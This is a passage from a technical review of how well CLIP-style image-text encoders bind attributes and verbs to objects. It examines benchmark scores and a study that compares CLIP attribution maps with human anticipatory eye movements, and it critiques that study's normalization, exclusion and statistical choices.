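|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 35.7 | 12.0 | 31.0 | 9.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 32.7 | 7.3 | 28.3 | 7.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION) | 56.3 | 23.3 | 35.0 | 8.3 |
| SigLIP-base | 61.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 67.3 | 37.0 | 37.3 | 12.3 |

The group scores make the encoders look worse at choosing captions than they are. One image often scores higher than the other with both captions, perhaps because it shows the objects in the captions more clearly. One caption then scores higher with the wrong image, even if each image scores higher with its own caption. Anudeep and Poddar remove the part of each image embedding that points towards the average of the two caption embeddings. They prove that this leaves every choice between captions unchanged and raises the group score to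 the text score.

The four-score total also avoids this problem when the swapped image and caption are the references. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, it is positive in 64.5% of Winoground cases, compared with 50% by chance.

On colour swaps, SigLIP is clearly better than OpenAI's CLIP. The training data also matter, since the LAION version of ViT-B/32 has the same architecture as OpenAI's but scores over 20 points higher on text. The box test showed the reverse, with OpenAI's ViT-B/16 locating nouns much better than the LAION version. This suggests that good noun maps don't predict good colour binding, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the two comparisons use different patch sizes.

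Scores on Winoground improve much less. Winoground is also a less specific test of binding, because some of its cases may require common sense or world knowledge, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out.

### Supplying the grammar from outside

A reader can still use the first table of the swap example to catch the false caption. In that caption, "red" describes "sphere", but the table matches "red" to the cube and "sphere" to the sphere. The two words match different objects, so the caption is probably wrong. However, the reader supplies the link between adjective and noun from the caption's grammar, and CLIP's score doesn't use that link.

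Several methods automate this kind of check. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) divides the image into crops, matches each phrase to the crop that fits it best and combines the matches. This consistently improves results without any training. Kang and colleagues train a small network that takes the similarities between all tokens and patches as input, and the network also does better than CLIP's usual score.

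Such similarities aren't always reliable for adjectives. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) finds that attribute words often match patches of the wrong object. Song and colleagues tried replacing CLIP's score with simple sums of token-patch similarities, and every version did worse than CLIP on SugarCrepe. They write that such a sum "measures presence and not assignment", because several words can match the same region without penalty.

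The BindCLIP method makes words compete for patches. It raises relation accuracy on ARO from 53.8% to 57.2% and attribute accuracy from 61.6% to 63.5%. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps rises from 62.3% to 65.5%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

Song and colleagues then removed the information about which word goes with which patch and left the rest of BindCLIP unchanged. Accuracy on relations fell by 0.97 points, but accuracy on attributes rose by 0.88. Song and colleagues suggest that BindCLIP can evaluate attributes from what is present in the image. That is hard to accept for swaps, where both captions mention the same objects and attributes. At least in BindCLIP, information about which patch a word matches didn't help match adjectives to nouns.

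## Verbs and expected objects: a comparison with human gaze

A verb such as "eat" names no object, so there is no bounding box for its map to match. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (August 2026), Murali Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó instead compare the maps with where people look. When people hear "The boy will eat", they tend to look at a cake before anyone mentions it, and CLIP's attributions also shift towards the cake at "eat". This is decent evidence that "eat" contributes to the match with edible things, but it doesn't show that CLIP represents who eats what.

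### Looking at the cake before it is named

In *Incremental interpretation at verbs*, Altmann and Kamide (1999) tracked people's eyes while they looked at a picture and listened to a sentence. One picture showed a boy with a birthday cake, a toy train and other toys. Some participants heard "The boy will eat the cake" and others heard "The boy will move the cake". The cake was the only edible object, but the boy could move any of the objects.

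In the first experiment, 24 participants judged whether each sentence could apply to its picture. They first looked at the target object before hearing its name on 54% of trials with constraining verbs such as "eat", compared with 38% of trials with verbs such as "move". For a second group of 24, who only looked and listened, the figures were 32% and 18%.

So people also look at the cake early after "move", but less often. These early looks may not be due to chance. When Altmann and Kamide asked 50 people to complete sentences such as "The boy will move the", the participants named the target about twice as often as any one of the other objects.

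A later study with photographs also found that people looked early at the expected object after constraining verbs. However, *Understanding Events by Eye and Ear* points out that "eat the" was 71 milliseconds shorter than "move the" in that study's recordings, which could explain much of the difference in timing.

### From attributions to gaze preferences

Murali Shankar and colleagues used 18 scenes, each with two captions that differ only in the verb, and four CLIP models. For each scene and caption, they did the following:

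1. Compute the attribution matrix for the picture and the full caption with Integrated Jacobians.
2. For each prefix of the caption ("The", "The boy" and so on), add up the rows of its tokens to get a map of the patches.
3. Set the negative numbers to zero and rescale the others so that they sum to one.
4. Add up the numbers inside each object's box, after widening the box by one patch on every side.
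5. Subtract the average for the other objects from the value for the target object. The result is the target preference.

The wider boxes include attribution that extends past an object's edge, but a box of 3 by 3 patches grows from 9 patches to 25, so the boxes of neighbouring objects may share patches.

Using prefixes only makes sense if the row for "eat" doesn't already contain information from the word "cake". CLIP meets this condition because its text encoder works from left to right, so the hidden vector at "eat" is the same whatever word comes later. In a bidirectional encoder, that vector could contain information from "cake", so a high attribution between "eat" and the cake in the image could come from the noun rather than the verb.

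Because of the left-to-right order, the hidden vector at "eat" can't depend on "cake", but the attribution still can. The table explains the score of the full caption, and "cake" may influence how much a change at "eat" affects the caption's embedding. This is probably not a serious problem, because both captions end in the same noun, which would have to affect the two verbs differently to create a verb effect. Giving CLIP "The boy will eat" as a complete caption and computing a separate table would rule out any influence from the noun. Murali Shankar and colleagues don't report this check.

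### The effect of the verb

The verb effect is the target preference with the constraining verb minus the target preference with the other verb. The region before the noun consists of the verb and the following "the".

| Model | Before the noun | At the noun | Change (interaction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.262 (p = 0.011) | −0.007 | −0.269 (p = 0.062) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp | 0.227 (p = 0.007) | 0.055 | −0.171 (p = 0.141) |
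| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 0.263 (p = 0.010) | 0.115 | −0.147 (p = 0.292) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DFN | 0.318 (p = 0.002) | −0.034 | −0.352 (p = 0.014) |
| All four together | 0.267 (p < 0.001) | 0.033 (p = 0.576) | −0.235 (p = 0.005) |

All four models show the verb effect before the noun, and it nearly disappears once the caption names the object. How well a model locates nouns doesn't seem to explain the size of the effect. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 did far better than the DataComp version in the box test, but their verb effects are similar.

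The combined p-values may be too small. The statistical model allows scenes and CLIP models to differ in their overall target preference, but not in how strongly the verb affects it. If all four models respond to the same few scenes, 72 results from 18 scenes contain much less information than 72 independent results. The separate tests for each model avoid this pooling, and they support the effect before the noun better than the interaction.

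Murali Shankar and colleagues call the interaction their key result, because it indicates that the verb matters specifically before the noun. But adding up prefixes and rescaling them can produce an interaction by itself. Suppose the picture has a cake and three toys, and the attributions before rescaling are as follows (with invented numbers):

| Prefix | Cake | Each toy | Difference | Target preference after rescaling |
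|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy will eat the" | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| "The boy will move the" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| "The boy will eat the cake" | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| "The boy will move the cake" | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The word "cake" adds 0.30 to the cake region's attribution in both captions. Before rescaling, the advantage of "eat" is 0.04 both before and at the noun, because the sum for the full caption still includes the verb's row. After rescaling, the advantage falls from 0.33 before the noun to 0.10 at the noun, because the noun makes the total much larger. Human gaze has a similar limit, since a person who is already looking at the cake can't look at it more. The interaction therefore fits the human pattern, but it's weak evidence that the verb's own contribution is temporary.

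### Baselines, failures and an excluded model

One baseline replaces the attributions with visual saliency, an estimate of how much each object stands out in the picture. Saliency doesn't depend on the caption, so its verb effect must be zero whatever the data. This rules out saliency alone as an explanation.

The text-only baseline is more informative. It uses the text encoder of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to compare each prefix with the objects' names. Its verb effect before the noun is 0.007 (p = 0.081). This is small partly because the similarities to the different names are all nearly equal, so Murali Shankar and colleagues instead compare test statistics, which are 1.78 for the baseline and at least 2.63 for the four CLIP models.

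They conclude that the effect becomes clear only when the model links the text to the scene. They may be right, but one result being significant and another not doesn't show that the two differ. The baseline is also at a disadvantage, because CLIP is never trained to compare two texts and one-word labels are unusual inputs for it. The text encoder alone may contain most of the association between "eat" and "cake".

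The best model, the ViT-L/14 trained on DFN, showed no early preference for the target in two notable scenes. Given "The woman will bathe", the map highlights the woman and not the baby. Murali Shankar and colleagues argue that this isn't really an error, because "bathe" without an object usually means that she bathes herself, and the model does find the baby once the caption names it. Given "The chef will slice", the model doesn't highlight the fish, and it still fails to find the fish when the caption names it. This looks like a failure to recognize the object, so it is weak evidence about how the model handles the verb.

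At least two of the scenes, including the one with the fish, seem to lie outside the published human experiment. Altmann and Kamide list 16 sentence pairs, not 18, and none of them mentions a chef or a fish. The comparison is also only between average patterns. Nobody has tested whether the scenes with the strongest verb effect in CLIP are also the ones where people look earliest.

Murali Shankar and colleagues also tested a fifth model, a ViT-B/16 trained on DFN, but excluded it because the target object had a negative attribution at the start of the verb. They suspect a problem with that model or their software. Because they based the exclusion on a measurement close to the result they wanted to measure, it would have been better to report the figures with and without this model. If its verb effect were zero, the average would fall from 0.267 to about 0.21. The box test gives no independent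 reason to exclude it, since its median energy there was higher than that of the DataComp ViT-B/16, which they kept.

### Four ways to normalize the attributions

The main results set negative values to zero, which is known as ReLU normalization. Murali Shankar and colleagues tried three alternatives:

| Normalization | Verb effect before the noun, range over models | Models with a significant effect |
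|---|---|---|
| ReLU: set negative values to zero | 0.227 to 0.318 | 4 of 4 |
| Shift: move the lowest object to zero | 0.098 to 0.256 | 3 of 4 |
| Softmax: turn values into shares with an exponential function | 0.001 to 0.002 | 2 of 4 |
| None: use the raw values | −4.42 to 0.226 | 0 of 4 |

With raw values, the estimate is even negative in three of the four models. Murali Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative attributions are unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task. That conclusion would fit the doubts about whether a negative value represents a real penalty.

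However, the Shift results suggest a different explanation. Shift adds the same amount to every object's value, which can't change target preference because that is a difference between objects. Shift should therefore give the same results as the raw values. It gives very different ones, so the calculation must include another step, probably rescaling the values to sum to one. If so, rescaling recovers the effect in three models without discarding any negative values. The raw values may fail mainly because a few scenes with very large attributions dominate the average. Testing zeroing and rescaling separately would settle this.

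Choosing the best of four methods also makes the main result look somewhat stronger than it is. A cautious correction multiplies the combined p-values by four. The p-value for the verb effect then stays below 0.004 and the one for the interaction rises to 0.02, so this choice alone doesn't explain the findings.

### Association or prediction?

CLIP's training objective directly rewards linking the word "eating" to food, because captions with that word often accompany pictures of food and the link helps the model choose the right picture. Murali Shankar and colleagues argue that the anticipatory pattern "cannot be attributed to a training signal", because CLIP never learns to predict the next word, but CLIP can produce this pattern without predicting anything.

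An association between "eat" and cakes would also highlight the cake for the caption "The cake will eat the boy". Distinguishing this caption from "The boy will eat the cake" requires binding each noun to its role, and CLIP is weak at this. *DisCoCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP scores 77.6% on a test where the verb distinguishes a right match from a wrong one, but only 57.9% when the subject and object are swapped. Guessing would give 50% on both.

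Murali Shankar and colleagues accept that their result may reflect a static association between verb and object. They reply that the human data from this experiment may reflect one too, and that such associations may be the basis of human prediction rather than an alternative to it. They claim only that CLIP provides a link from the words to preferences among the objects in a scene.

Research on people partly supports this reply. In *The time course of anticipatory constraint integration*, Kukona, Fang and colleagues (2011) played sentences such as "Toby arrests the crook" while participants saw Toby, a crook, a policeman and other characters. After "arrests", participants looked at the policeman nearly as often as at the crook, although Toby was already making the arrest. The small advantage for the crook suggests that they also used the sentence's structure.

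Hintz, Meyer and Huettig (2017), in *Predictors of Verb-Mediated Anticipatory Eye Movements in the Visual World*, asked people how common it is for an apple to be peeled and, separately, which nouns come to mind for "peel". Only the first measure predicted early looks at the apple. One could check which measure better predicts CLIP's attributions for the same verbs and objects.

Murali Shankar and colleagues propose two follow-up designs. One would show two edible objects, one strongly and one weakly associated with "eat". If only the strength of the association matters, CLIP should favour the first, even though the boy could eat either. The other design would keep the verb and change the person, as Kamide, Altmann and Haywood (2003) did in *The time-course of prediction in incremental sentence processing*. Their example scene shows a man, a girl, a motorbike and a carousel, as well as beer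 and sweets. The table gives the share of trials with a look at the motorbike, averaged with the equivalent looks at the other three objects:

| Sentence so far | During the verb | Between the verb and the noun |
|---|---|---|
| "The man will ride" | 9% | 10% |
| "The girl will ride" | 6% | 7% |
| "The man will taste" | 6% | 3% |
| "The girl will taste" | 6% | 3% |

Replacing the girl with the man increases looks at the motorbike by 3 points after "ride" but not at all after "taste". If "man" and "ride" were each associated with motorbikes separately, the replacement would add the same amount after both verbs. The same comparison would work for CLIP, as long as researchers also check the values before rescaling, because rescaling can itself create an interaction.

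Even a positive result might only mean that CLIP associates the combination of "man" and "ride" with motorbikes. A study by Kamide, Scheepers and Altmann, described by Kukona and colleagues, provides a better test of roles. Its scene shows a hare, a fox and a cabbage. In sentences like "The hare will eat the cabbage", people looked at the cabbage on 30% of trials and at the fox on 13% before hearing the last noun. In sentences like "The hare will be eaten by the fox", they looked at the fox on 27% and at the cabbage on 20%. Both sentences begin with the hare and involve eating, so a map that moved from the cabbage to the fox would be much better evidence that CLIP uses the grammar. CLIP scored 57.9% on swapped subjects and objects, so a large shift would be surprising.
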